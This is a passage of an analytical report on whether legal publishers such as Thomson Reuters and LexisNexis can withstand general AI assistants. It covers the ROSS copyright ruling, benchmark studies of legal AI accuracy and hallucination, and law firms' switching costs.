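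The nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS, since headnotes are published and largely factual. On the amount taken, ROSS pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes. That is about 22,400 headnotes, ten times the number the court ruled on, so the percentage presumably covers every headnote that Thomson Reuters accuses ROSS of copying. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work and that ROSS had taken more than it needed.

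The court also decided the market factor in favor of Thomson Reuters. ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices, and won over some law firms. The court counted harm to a second market as well, the sale of headnotes as training data, which it called "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search tool on headnotes, and the judges held that a market could exist even without outside licensees, according to Mills.

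This reasoning about licensing can be criticised as circular. An owner can always say that it might have sold a licence, so almost any unpaid copying would harm some possible market, and Thomson Reuters had refused to sell one to ROSS. But Thomson Reuters could have won the market factor without the licensing argument, because ROSS was taking Westlaw's subscribers. Direct competition weighed heavily against ROSS on both purpose and market effect, so a copier that does not compete with Westlaw would have a better case on both.

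### How far the ruling reaches

While the appeal was pending, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360 that Westlaw's editorial content "cannot be used without our consent". The court's ruling was much narrower. It covered 2,243 headnotes, or 0.008% of the total, although its reasoning should extend to most others that editors wrote in their own words. The court did not rule on the Key Number System because ROSS forfeited the point by not challenging the system's originality in its briefs. Bibas had found the system original but left other disputes about it for later, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in the judicial opinions themselves, which remain free to all.

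Treatises and practice guides probably have stronger protection than headnotes. Their authors choose the structure, the examples and the advice, so a copier would find it harder to argue that the work is largely factual or that there are few ways to write it. A citator's warning flags probably have weaker protection, because the statement that one case overruled another is close to a fact, and copyright does not protect facts.

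The decision binds federal trial courts only in the Third Circuit. In June 2025, a district court in California, where Anthropic is based, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use but that storing pirated copies for the purpose was not. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion. Thomson Reuters might still be able to sue an AI company in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit and is where many American companies are incorporated. Wolters Kluwer's European commentary falls under a 2019 European Union directive that lets companies mine text for commercial purposes unless the owner has reserved its rights.

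ROSS could still get the ruling overturned. It asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had repeatedly "asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the court refused on 2 December and that ROSS's lawyers say they will ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The usual 90-day deadline falls in early March 2027. The justices accept only a small fraction of such requests.

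### Rivals that start from court opinions

ROSS lost partly because it had a lawful alternative to copying Thomson Reuters' content. The same reasoning protects a rival that uses such an alternative, since a company that trains only on court opinions copies nothing that Thomson Reuters owns.

Making training memos without copying headnotes has also become far cheaper. To write 25,000 memos with a language model, a company might have it read five opinions for each memo. At 6,000 tokens per opinion, that makes 750 million tokens, which costs $750 at $1 per million. Writing the questions would add about $13, and having lawyers check a sample would cost more than both. Even so, a company in ROSS's position today would save very little by copying headnotes, so few rivals still need to do the copying that Thomson Reuters has won the right to block.

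A rival may also have a model write its own headnotes from the opinions. Copyright in a headnote covers the editor's words, so anyone may state the same point of law. Even an identical sentence does not infringe if its writer arrived at it independently. The legal risk is greater if the rival trained the model on Westlaw headnotes as examples, because that is roughly what ROSS did, and for the same purpose. A model that memorized some headnotes in earlier training might also reproduce them, so a careful company would compare the model's headnotes with Westlaw's before selling them. But Westlaw's terms might forbid a competitor from making that comparison.

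A rival that used a model to write its own headnotes would have little protection for them. American law gives no copyright to text without a human author, so anyone could copy them. The same would be true of any headnotes that Thomson Reuters left entirely to a model.

### General assistants that learned from the web

The maker of a general AI assistant may have trained it on some headnotes collected from web pages along with other text. Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for such a company. Kevin Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, considers the ruling bad news for the makers of generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that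 copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately.

Two parts of the ruling support Madigan's reading. The court did not excuse ROSS's copying on the ground that customers never saw the headnotes, or on the ground that there was no established licensing market. AI companies have made both arguments or could make them.

Other parts favour the AI companies. ROSS sold one product, which did the same job as Westlaw. An assistant such as Claude also writes code and edits letters, and headnotes would make up a tiny share of its training text, so its maker could argue that it used the headnotes to teach the model language in general. That defence would be weaker if the company promoted the assistant for legal research. The assistant's ability to write new text could help or hurt the company's case, because it makes the product less like Westlaw but also means that the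 assistant might repeat a headnote to a user, which ROSS's search engine never did.

A publisher would first have to prove that the AI company copied its content, which ROSS did not contest on appeal. Westlaw is behind a password, so its headnotes reach the open web mainly when somebody else posts them. If an AI company got past the password itself, the publisher could also challenge how it obtained the text. Canadian news publishers made a similar claim against Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mills, they allege that Anthropic scraped their sites in breach of their terms of service and circumvented technical barriers.

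A legal publisher could plausibly win such a case in Delaware, and the Bartz settlement suggests the damages might be large. Winning would not stop the assistant from using public court opinions to answer legal questions, which is the competition investors feared.

### Subscribers who give licensed text to an assistant

Lawyers can also bring the publishers' content to the assistant, by pasting a practice guide into Claude or uploading a folder of downloads. The ROSS ruling is only a limited guide to this use, because the lawyer is copying text to get an answer, which doesn't require training a model on it. A law firm that copies a few pages to answer a client's question is not building a rival to Westlaw, so it has a better fair use argument than ROSS had. A firm that saved whole treatises so it could cancel its subscription would have a much weaker argument.

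The subscription contract may forbid copying that copyright law would allow. If the subscriber copies anyway, the publisher can cut off access or sue for breach. The maker of the assistant has not signed that contract, so the publisher would have to show that the maker wrongly caused the subscriber to break it. Thomson Reuters brought such a claim, called tortious interference with contract, against ROSS, but the claim was not among the questions on appeal. Such a claim would be hard to prove against a company whose product accepts whatever file a user uploads. If the company kept the text and trained a model on it, though, the publisher could sue it directly for copying.

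Breaking a publisher's terms may also weaken a fair use defence. According to Brinsa, the court noted in a footnote that ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in ROSS, after learning that this violated the terms. One employee pretended to be a solo practitioner when asking about an account, and another signed in as a student without revealing his employer. The judges left open whether good faith still matters to fair use, but said that if it does, this conduct counted against ROSS.

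Enforcing the terms against ordinary subscribers is harder. A publisher can look for mass downloads, but it is unlikely to notice a lawyer pasting three paragraphs into an AI assistant, and if it sued, it would be suing its own customer.

Licence terms on collections of court opinions, like those in dispute between Fastcase and Alexi, bind only the companies that agreed to them. A rival that gets the same opinions from CourtListener has made no such agreement with Fastcase, Clio or Thomson Reuters.

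## Whether proprietary content makes AI answers more reliable

The right to stop others from copying headnotes and treatises gives publishers little protection if an AI assistant answers legal questions just as well without that material. Publishers say a model needs their content to get the law right. Researchers have shown that AI models do better legal research when they can search legal documents, but they have shown much less about whether those documents have to come from a publisher.

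### How grounding works and where it fails

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, and it often knows little about obscure cases. Grounding gives it documents to work from. Software turns the lawyer's question into a search, retrieves passages that look relevant, and passes them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer with citations, and some products check the citations before the lawyer sees them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested early AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found errors at every step.

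The search can retrieve material that is irrelevant to the question. One bar exam question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The real issue was negligence, but Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Magesh and colleagues think the tool searched its database without first working out which area of law the question involved.

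Retrieval can also fail because most systems look for text that resembles the question. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea. A passage on the right subject may still come from the wrong state, or from a case that a later court overruled.

The model may misread a passage even when it has retrieved the right one. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research described the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as the opposite of what it was. In another answer, the tool presented a defendant's statement as the court's ruling.

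The last step is checking the citations. Software can easily confirm that a cited case exists, but it has more trouble confirming that the case supports the sentence citing it. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case by another judge. Checking can also do harm. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations flagged by KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, but kept the sentences that relied on them, which would have left lawyers with no link to follow for the claims most likely to be wrong.

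A publisher's content can improve the search and the final check, but it helps less with the step in between, where the result depends mostly on how well the model reads.

### What counts as an error

Magesh and colleagues sorted answers into three groups. An accurate answer is factually right and cites sources that support its main claims. A hallucinated answer contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the claim. An incomplete answer either fails to address the question or gives correct information without citations. According to *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the study, citing a real source that does not support the claim may be worse than inventing a case, because the real citation makes a wrong answer look trustworthy.

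The companies used narrower definitions of hallucination. In a February 2024 interview, a Thomson Reuters executive said that grounding reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but appeared to be counting only invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

### The Stanford study of 2024

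The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not pick the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. Between March and May 2024, the team asked the questions of three publishers' products and GPT-4, then a leading general model, which had no database to search. People graded the answers. On a sample of 48 answers, a separate grader agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

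| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the publishers' tools, which fits the publishers' argument. But a third of the answers from Westlaw's tool still contained a hallucination, even though it could search cases, statutes, headnotes, the Key Number System and KeyCite. Those sources are most of what Thomson Reuters says sets it apart. Leaving out incomplete answers raises the share to 44%, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, which answered without retrieving any documents.

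Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and poor retrieval in 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. Some answers had more than one cause. Westlaw's tool often found a useful document and then misread it. More content would not have fixed that, but a better model might have, and the publishers' rivals can use better models too. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more room for mistakes.

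Expert commentary alone was a poor basis for answering questions about case law. Ask Practical Law AI could draw only on Practical Law's more than 90,000 resources, and it failed to give a complete answer to most of the questions.

### How the publishers replied

In a statement reproduced in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into primary law and that the researchers should have used Westlaw's tool, "the right tool for this work". The objection was fair, but the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the first results appeared, and the Westlaw tool was accurate twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

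Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, then said the company's own tests showed accuracy of about 90%. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company used hundreds of real questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a senior lawyer settling disagreements. Strict grading explains only part of the gap, because counting every incomplete answer in the Stanford study as right would have raised Westlaw's score there from 42% to only 67%. The remaining 23 points must come from the choice of questions or from different judgements about what is false. The Stanford questions were deliberately difficult, and the researchers did not present them as typical of what lawyers ask. Dahn also told customers not to treat the tool as a replacement for thorough research.

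LexisNexis responded inconsistently to the study. Its product chief, Jeff Pfeifer, said the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Within weeks, LexisNexis (2024) was promoting the study's results as proof that its product was better than Thomson Reuters'.

These rates are out of date. LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool by June 2024, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since.

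### The comparison the premise needs

The Stanford study nearly isolated the value of Westlaw's content by testing both Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 alone, the model the tool appeared to run on. But GPT-4 alone had no legal documents, so any advantage for Westlaw's tool could have come from public court opinions, which a rival can get elsewhere, rather than from the headnotes or KeyCite. The two systems also had different instructions.

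A better test would ask the same model the same questions with no legal database, then with open law such as CourtListener's collection, and then with open law plus a publisher's content. The improvement from the first run to the second would measure the value of public documents, and any further improvement in the third would measure the value of proprietary content. Researchers could then add the citator, the headnotes and the treatises one at a time to see which of them matter.

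Such a test would have to be fairly large. If adding the publisher's content changed the result on a third of 200 questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to eight percentage points. Outsiders would also need the publishers' cooperation. At the time of the Stanford study, LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access, so the researchers had to paste in each question by hand.

Most studies instead compare finished products. That helps a lawyer choosing between them but says little about the content.

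### Products without a major publisher's library

The testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT with three specialist legal research products in July 2025. Its *VLAIR* (2025) used 200 questions on American law, mostly written by large law firms, and dropped one because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, citing relevant and valid sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

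ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. It was more accurate than their average on five of the ten types of question and matched it on a sixth. The legal products scored six points higher on sources, but this added only 2.4 points to their weighted total. ChatGPT did better on sources only when the question called for the latest information, because it could search the whole web.

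Vals AI concluded that a proprietary database distinguishes a product, "even if composed mainly of publicly available data". By that description, the six points measure the benefit of a well-organized collection of mostly public law. None of the three companies is a major legal publisher with a long-established library of treatises, so the result is weak evidence of the value of such a library.

A group of practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI and scored 69%, below all four products, which scored between 74% and 78%. The lawyers could use any other research tool, presumably including Westlaw or LexisNexis. Their low score is weak evidence against the databases because they wrote shorter answers, which may have cost them points for omissions. They also did better than the products on four types of question, including some that required judgement or an understanding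 of context.

The companies with the most at stake are missing from the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but later withdrew, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters had entered CoCounsel in an earlier Vals study of tasks such as summarizing documents. Vals let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. Companies with bad scores are more likely to withdraw, so the published average for legal products may be too high. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

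For a meeting in Southern California in February 2025, three law librarians compared three publishers' products, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI, on three research scenarios. All three products handled basic questions competently but were sometimes inconsistent, according to LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025). Three scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate, and the comparison did not include a general assistant working from free sources.

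### General models with free law

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, last updated on 17 August 2026, tests what general models can do with free sources. Each model gets a search tool for CourtListener, ordinary web search, and software for reading the pages it finds, but has no access to Westlaw, LexisNexis or a commercial citator. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed what a correct answer must contain. The published scores cover 208 questions.

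Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 91% of the available points, but it met every requirement on only 55% of the questions. The average question has about nine requirements, so even a model that met each one 94% of the time, independently, would meet all of them on only about 55% of questions. Vals emphasizes the stricter score because a partly correct answer can look sound while omitting a critical point.

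Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on 50% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 48%. Opus 5's lead, which Vals calls clear, is 12 questions and could be due to chance. Opus 5 took about 31 minutes and cost $6.76 per question. It got 77% of the health law questions completely right but only 41% of those on family law.

A citator should help most with questions about whether a rule is still good law or how it has changed over time. The models, working without a commercial citator, got 27% of these completely right, close to their average of 28% on all questions, which is the most awkward result for the publishers. They did worse, at 21%, when they had to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions. These figures average strong and weak models. On the questions about changing law, Claude Opus 4.8 got 48% right and GPT-5.5 got 31%. A citator might have raised all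 these scores, so the results suggest only that lacking one is not the models' main weakness.

Another AI model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. Vals found that it agreed with the majority of three human experts 87% of the time, slightly more often than the individual experts did. That is accurate enough to compare models, though small differences between them are less reliable.

An assistant with access to freely available law can do much of the research, but nearly half of its answers still leave something out or get something wrong. It is unclear how many of those failures a publisher's content would fix. Many of them involve combining sources the model could already find, so better models may help more than additional documents.

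### What free sources lack

There is better evidence of what databases add to the narrower task of checking citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a set of 1,300 passages, mostly excerpts from real appeal briefs, and planted errors in many of them, including nonexistent cases, altered quotations, wrong page numbers and false descriptions of what a court had decided. They used 390 of the passages to test whether AI models could find the errors.

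OpenAI's GPT-5 found 58% of the errors unaided and 84% when it could search CourtListener and the web. Of these tests, this one comes closest to comparing one model with and without legal data, but the version with data could also take up to 30 steps, so part of the gain may come from the extra work. Most of the warnings from both versions were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with a CourtListener connector, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its warnings were right.

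CourtListener, a free database, failed to find 132 of the genuine citations in the test passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker model, flagged 66% of these as errors, apparently because it treated cases missing from the database as invented. GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed 40 of the citations by other means, such as a web search. A better model can therefore compensate for some of the gaps in a free database.

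GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of checking is limited by access to information, however good the model is.

This is the strongest evidence for the publishers' argument, but it mostly concerns page numbers and missing opinions, which Free Law Project is working to supply.

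Better models alone have not eliminated false citations. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that named a nonexistent case or the wrong one fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Lawyers therefore still need to check citations against a database, as the researchers did with CourtListener and Westlaw.

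### Practical guidance remains largely untested

Nearly all of these tests use questions that lawyers can answer from statutes, regulations and court opinions, so they favour free sources. The publishers' treatises and practice guides, which are harder to recreate, should matter more for practical questions that court opinions don't cover. The Stanford team tested a product built on that material, but used questions about the law itself. A fair test would use questions that practice guides are written to answer, and compare the guides with the free articles that law firms publish online.

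Companies that sell legal AI have published their own tests, but these do not show whether proprietary content makes answers more reliable. Harvey chose case law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*. This shows that such problems exist, but not how often lawyers encounter them. Midpage tests AI agents that search its 14 million cases, including filings that are not publicly available. Running the same agents without those filings would show what the private documents add. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) reports that the company's model performs competitively with Claude Opus 4.8, but this result compares two models rather than two sets of sources.

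### The Wikipedia anecdote

Publishers' supporters often argue from examples instead. Early in 2026, a company's top in-house lawyer tried Claude for contract review and found that it had taken information from Wikipedia. A company founder posted about it on X, and the post spread on LinkedIn. Wong (2026) retold the story a few weeks later in *Legal AI is splitting in two*, published in Fortune. Wong is chief product officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools that use proprietary content.

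Wong calls Claude and ChatGPT "remarkably capable" and says the trouble was that Claude had no legal database to search, so it used the open web. That account is reasonable, and it shows why it matters which sources an AI answer is based on, since a lawyer could not cite Wikipedia to a court as authority for a rule of law.

The story is weaker evidence about proprietary content. Wong does not report what Claude took from Wikipedia or whether it was wrong. The job was contract review, and elsewhere in the article Wong lists comparing contracts with a company's own playbook among the tasks that need no authoritative legal sources. If the general counsel did need the law, a connection to a free collection of court opinions might have been enough. Wong also claims that any system without authoritative sources will fail in similar ways at work that requires them. If "authoritative" means a publisher's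 content, the Vals results from August contradict this claim, at least for research questions, because Claude Opus 5 earned most of the available points without such content.

An anecdote from Canada suggests that an AI assistant can do well without proprietary content. National Magazine's *A breakthrough in legal research?* describes using Claude Cowork to search CanLII, a free database of Canadian court decisions, and calls the result cheaper and in many ways better than LexisNexis's Protégé. This is one writer's opinion, and Canada has an unusually good free database. Liu and colleagues describe CanLII's coverage as generally complete for decisions since 2001.

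Lawyers also get into trouble with the publishers' own tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The paper also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Such a count can't show which product is safer without data on how many lawyers and litigants use each one.

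## Client relationships and the cost of switching

A general AI assistant can answer many legal questions without a publisher's content, but a law firm may still keep paying the publisher because leaving costs money, takes time and carries risk. Dan Coatsworth, head of markets at the investment platform AJ Bell, said RELX had prospered for decades because lawyers had built its services into their daily work, according to Global Legal Post's *Legaltech suppliers shrug off Claude AI threat worries*. Claude weakens some of a firm's ties to its publisher much more than others. These ties include a contract, staff who know the product, software links to the firm's own documents, agreed security terms, and someone to call when an answer looks wrong.

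### What retention rates can show

Thomson Reuters reports a 92% retention rate for 2025, which is below the usual rate of around 95% that gu-log gives for software built for one industry. A company that keeps 92% of its customers each year loses about a third of them in five years.

The 92% rate also covers the whole company, including its tax business. Accounting firms use Thomson Reuters software to collect client data, file tax returns and manage their practices. Replacing that software is harder than changing a search service, so the rate for Westlaw alone could be quite different.

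Long contracts can raise a publisher's retention rate by keeping customers from leaving sooner. Suppose every customer had a three-year contract and a third of the contracts expired each year. A publisher that lost 8% of all its customers in a year would have lost 24% of those whose contracts expired. At that rate, about 28% of contracts would have expired in the ten months since the February sell-off, so most customers would not yet have had to choose between the publisher and Claude.

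Wolters Kluwer's chief executive, Stacey Caywood, reported "solid renewals across the group" in the company's *2026 Half-Year Report*. Legal and regulatory products bring in only about a sixth of the group's revenue, so her remark is weak evidence about whether lawyers are renewing.

Retention rates can't show why customers stay. Some stay because the product is better and others because leaving is a nuisance, and publishers are more likely to lose the second group if Claude makes leaving easier.

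### Contracts and bundles

In *Why the Market Overreacted to Claude's Legal Skills Announcement*, Crutchfield (2026) explains that publishers prefer multiyear contracts with their larger customers. At renewal, the two sides negotiate hard over many products at once. Crutchfield, who runs a consulting firm, doubts that a customer saves much unless it drops the publisher completely. He asks how easily a law firm could give up Law360, LexisNexis's legal news service.

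A bundle discount can wipe out the savings from dropping one product. Suppose a publisher charges $60,000 for a research database, $40,000 for a news service and $30,000 for a drafting tool, but sells all three together for $100,000. A firm that replaces the drafting tool with Claude and buys the other two at full price still pays the publisher $100,000.

In *10 Years Building Vertical Software*, Bustamante, the founder of Doctrine, says he thinks contracts like the two-year one for a Bloomberg Terminal, the financial data service, will protect revenue for about 24 months even where the underlying advantage is disappearing. He believes the market is right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and that a share price could fall 60% while revenue stays flat. However, if two-year contracts start at different times, half of them expire within a year, so the protection wears off gradually.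 He also says large organizations take 12 to 18 months to buy a replacement, which would slow the losses.

A law firm is still bound by any contract it has already signed with a publisher, but it can mention Claude as an alternative at the next negotiation. The publisher may then have to cut its price to keep the firm, even if the firm never seriously meant to leave.

### Habits and training

Lawyers spend years learning how to search Westlaw or LexisNexis efficiently, and many don't want to start again with another product. Claude accepts questions in plain language, so lawyers have much less to learn.

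Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026) describes the cost of leaving a specialist AI tool as only "familiarity and a migration weekend", and argues that this cost falls whenever general models improve. Activant invests in legal technology, and its remark is about tools built on public data, not about Westlaw. The reasoning applies to a legal database's search interface, but not to the treatises in the database.

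The publishers' own AI assistants also accept questions in plain language. That helps the publishers keep customers who might have moved to Claude, but it makes it easier for a Westlaw customer to move to LexisNexis. The two companies could compete harder on price even if neither loses many customers to Anthropic.

Lawyers' habits can also change while a subscription continues. A lawyer might begin a task in Claude, write most of the memo there, and open Westlaw only at the end to check the citations. In *Why Anthropic’s AI tool is sparking turmoil for data and software firms*, AJ Bell's Martin Gamble calls the publishers' subscriptions "sticky" but warns that clients may stop paying for "seats", meaning individual users. Thomson Reuters says it doesn't charge per user, so it might not lose revenue straight away. But at renewal, a firm whose lawyers now used the database for an hour a week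 might ask for a smaller package.

### Links to a firm's documents

Large law firms keep their files in document management systems such as iManage and NetDocuments, which sort documents by client and case. These systems also enforce ethical walls, which stop lawyers working for one client from seeing another client's confidential papers, so firms could not use an AI tool that ignored these walls.

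Connecting an AI tool properly to a law firm's document system takes work. According to Mandal and Sinha (2026), in *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape*, Harvey's link to iManage respects ethical walls and saves drafts to the right case with a record of each version. They think such links are valuable but that a well-funded competitor can eventually match them.

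LawNext's *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic released more than 20 connectors between Claude and the software that law firms and legal departments use. Activant lists iManage and NetDocuments among them. The connectors may not work as well as Harvey's, but a firm can now use Claude with its own files.

The legal publishers don't own iManage or NetDocuments, and the company that stores a firm's records is in a stronger position than they are. Ed Walters, an executive at Clio, says his company has handled some law firms' billing for a decade and holds information about all their past matters, which gives an AI tool useful context (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Niche firms thought they were safe from AI carnage. They're not*). Walters has an obvious interest in saying so, but a firm would find ten years of client records much harder to move than a search subscription.

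### Security and confidentiality

In February, Chris Audet and Ron Friedmann of the technology research and advisory firm Gartner wrote that Anthropic's tool was not a commercial threat to LexisNexis, Harvey or Legora, because the specialist products draw on primary law, have better security controls and support complex legal work. Harvey gets its American case law from LexisNexis under an agreement, so their argument doesn't depend on who owns the content.

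Two of these reasons weakened in May, when Claude gained a connection to CourtListener's court opinions and 12 new plugins for particular areas of practice. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, Audet said many clients were by then comparing general AI tools with legal ones and asking which to invest in next. He also considered the May release bigger than the first. These clients evidently regard Claude as a possible alternative to a publisher, though they haven't necessarily left one.

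Security is the reason for not switching that has held up best. A law firm has to know where client papers go, who can read them and whether the supplier will train a model on them. Artificial Lawyer pointed out in February that firms would need an enterprise licence, a contract for large organizations, to use Anthropic's plugins safely. Activant says that a February ruling in New York, *United States v. Heppner*, tightened the standard for attorney-client privilege when people use AI. Privilege keeps a client's communications with a lawyer out of an opponent's hands, so a firm has good reason to be careful about adopting a new AI product.

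But a company mostly has to cross this barrier once. If it has already approved Claude for its engineers and finance staff, the legal department can build on that approval. Thomson Reuters tells investors that corporate customers' security reviews are lengthening its sales cycles and that corporations want fewer suppliers. Both trends could favour whichever AI product a customer's other departments already use.

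### Someone to hold responsible

Lawyers often prefer a familiar supplier because that choice seems easier to defend if something goes wrong. Above the Law's *What Anthropic's Release of Claude Legal Skills Means for Solos and Smalls* (2026) compares this to the old saying that nobody was ever fired for buying IBM. Many lawyers in small firms believe no one ever got into trouble for relying on Westlaw or Lexis, although the article notes that AI hallucinations have made this untrue.

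Courts hold lawyers responsible for false citations, whichever product supplied them. Relying on a publisher's product may make the mistake look more excusable, but the lawyer still has a duty to check. Activant argues that AI companies aren't equipped to provide professional indemnity, the insurance that covers a lawyer's mistakes. This limitation protects law firms from competition from AI companies more than it protects publishers, because a publisher isn't the client's lawyer either.

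Legal publishers have staff whom clients can call for help. Crutchfield recalls the outrage when Thomson Reuters tried to end its 24-hour research helpdesk. Anthropic could hire lawyers to staff a similar service, but that would add to its costs. Crutchfield doubts that a company selling to every industry will want the trouble.

### Which advantages are hardest to copy

Mandal and Sinha's paper, published by Stanford in June, ranks five advantages for companies that build AI products for one industry. The last column of the table below applies their ranking to legal publishers.

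| Advantage, weakest first | What it means | What legal publishers have |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows and interface | Working procedures and screens designed for one kind of user | Familiar search and drafting tools |
| Specialist tools and connections | Software linking a model to the customer's systems and the industry's tools | Citators, and links to other companies' document systems |
| Built-in compliance | Access controls and records that satisfy regulators | Security terms that many firms have already approved |
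| Data-driven "brain" | Curated public data combined with the customer's own records | Organized law, but few of a law firm's client records |
| Embedded judgement | Experts' decisions written into software, which improves as experts use it | Editors' and practitioners' judgement, much of it in written form |

Workflows rank last because a competitor can copy them with enough effort. Mandal and Sinha illustrate this with Decagon, whose AI agents handle customer service for the online bank Chime. Decagon built Chime's procedures, such as those for lost cards, into its software, and a general model would not have had them. But a rival, Sierra, does the same kind of work, and buyers test the two against each other.

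Mandal and Sinha don't include customer relationships among the five. They treat them as a result of good distribution, which can strengthen a good product but can't protect a company by itself. This weakens the claim that relationships alone will save the publishers, whose protection then depends more on their data and expertise.

The ranking is based on examples, several of which rely on the companies' own figures, and it does not measure how many customers leave. Mandal and Sinha write that the three publishers still have a strong grip on exclusive access to primary law, which is wrong for the United States. An advantage that is easy to copy can also keep a customer for years. Few firms want to change their billing system, for example, even though any competitor can build one.

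### What lawyers use

The typical firm among the 100 highest-earning in the United States has 18 AI tools in use, 6 in trials and 22 under consideration, according to Activant. It cites a 2025 survey by SKILLS and Fringe Legal but does not give the number of firms that answered. Activant takes the figures as a sign that buyers are running a "tournament" and feel little loyalty. But a count of tools doesn't show whether that is right or whether firms are adding AI tools without cancelling their research databases, which would be better for the publishers.

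Mark Doble, who runs Alexi, made a similar point to Balakrishnan. He said most lawyers surveyed by the American Bar Association were interested in ChatGPT, yet many also relied on Thomson Reuters and on smaller companies such as his own. LawNext reports that Anthropic said lawyers had become the most engaged group of office workers using Claude Cowork. That compares lawyers with other Cowork users, so it doesn't show how many lawyers use Cowork or whether they use Westlaw less.

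Some figures that look like market research are guesses by AI models. For Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Can Absorb Up To 40% of Inhouse Legal Tech Spend* (2026), the site's founder, Richard Tromans, asked Claude what share of legal technology spending it would take over in three to five years. Claude answered 25% to 40% for companies' legal departments and 3% to 8% for large law firms. ChatGPT gave 16% to 28% for small legal departments and 5% to 10% for large firms. The two models probably learned from much of the same commentary, so their rough agreement adds little evidence that either is right. Tromans's explanation of why the groups differ is more useful because it is based on the work they do and the suppliers they know.

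### A large litigation firm

Large litigation firms have the most reasons to stay with Westlaw and LexisNexis. According to Crutchfield, law firms account for most of the two services' use and revenue, mainly for lawsuits, research and regulatory compliance. He argues that law firms will use the services as long as courts do. A firm that misses a decision could lose a case worth far more than a subscription. Artificial Lawyer concluded in February that most large firms lacked a "huge driver" to drop the products they had.

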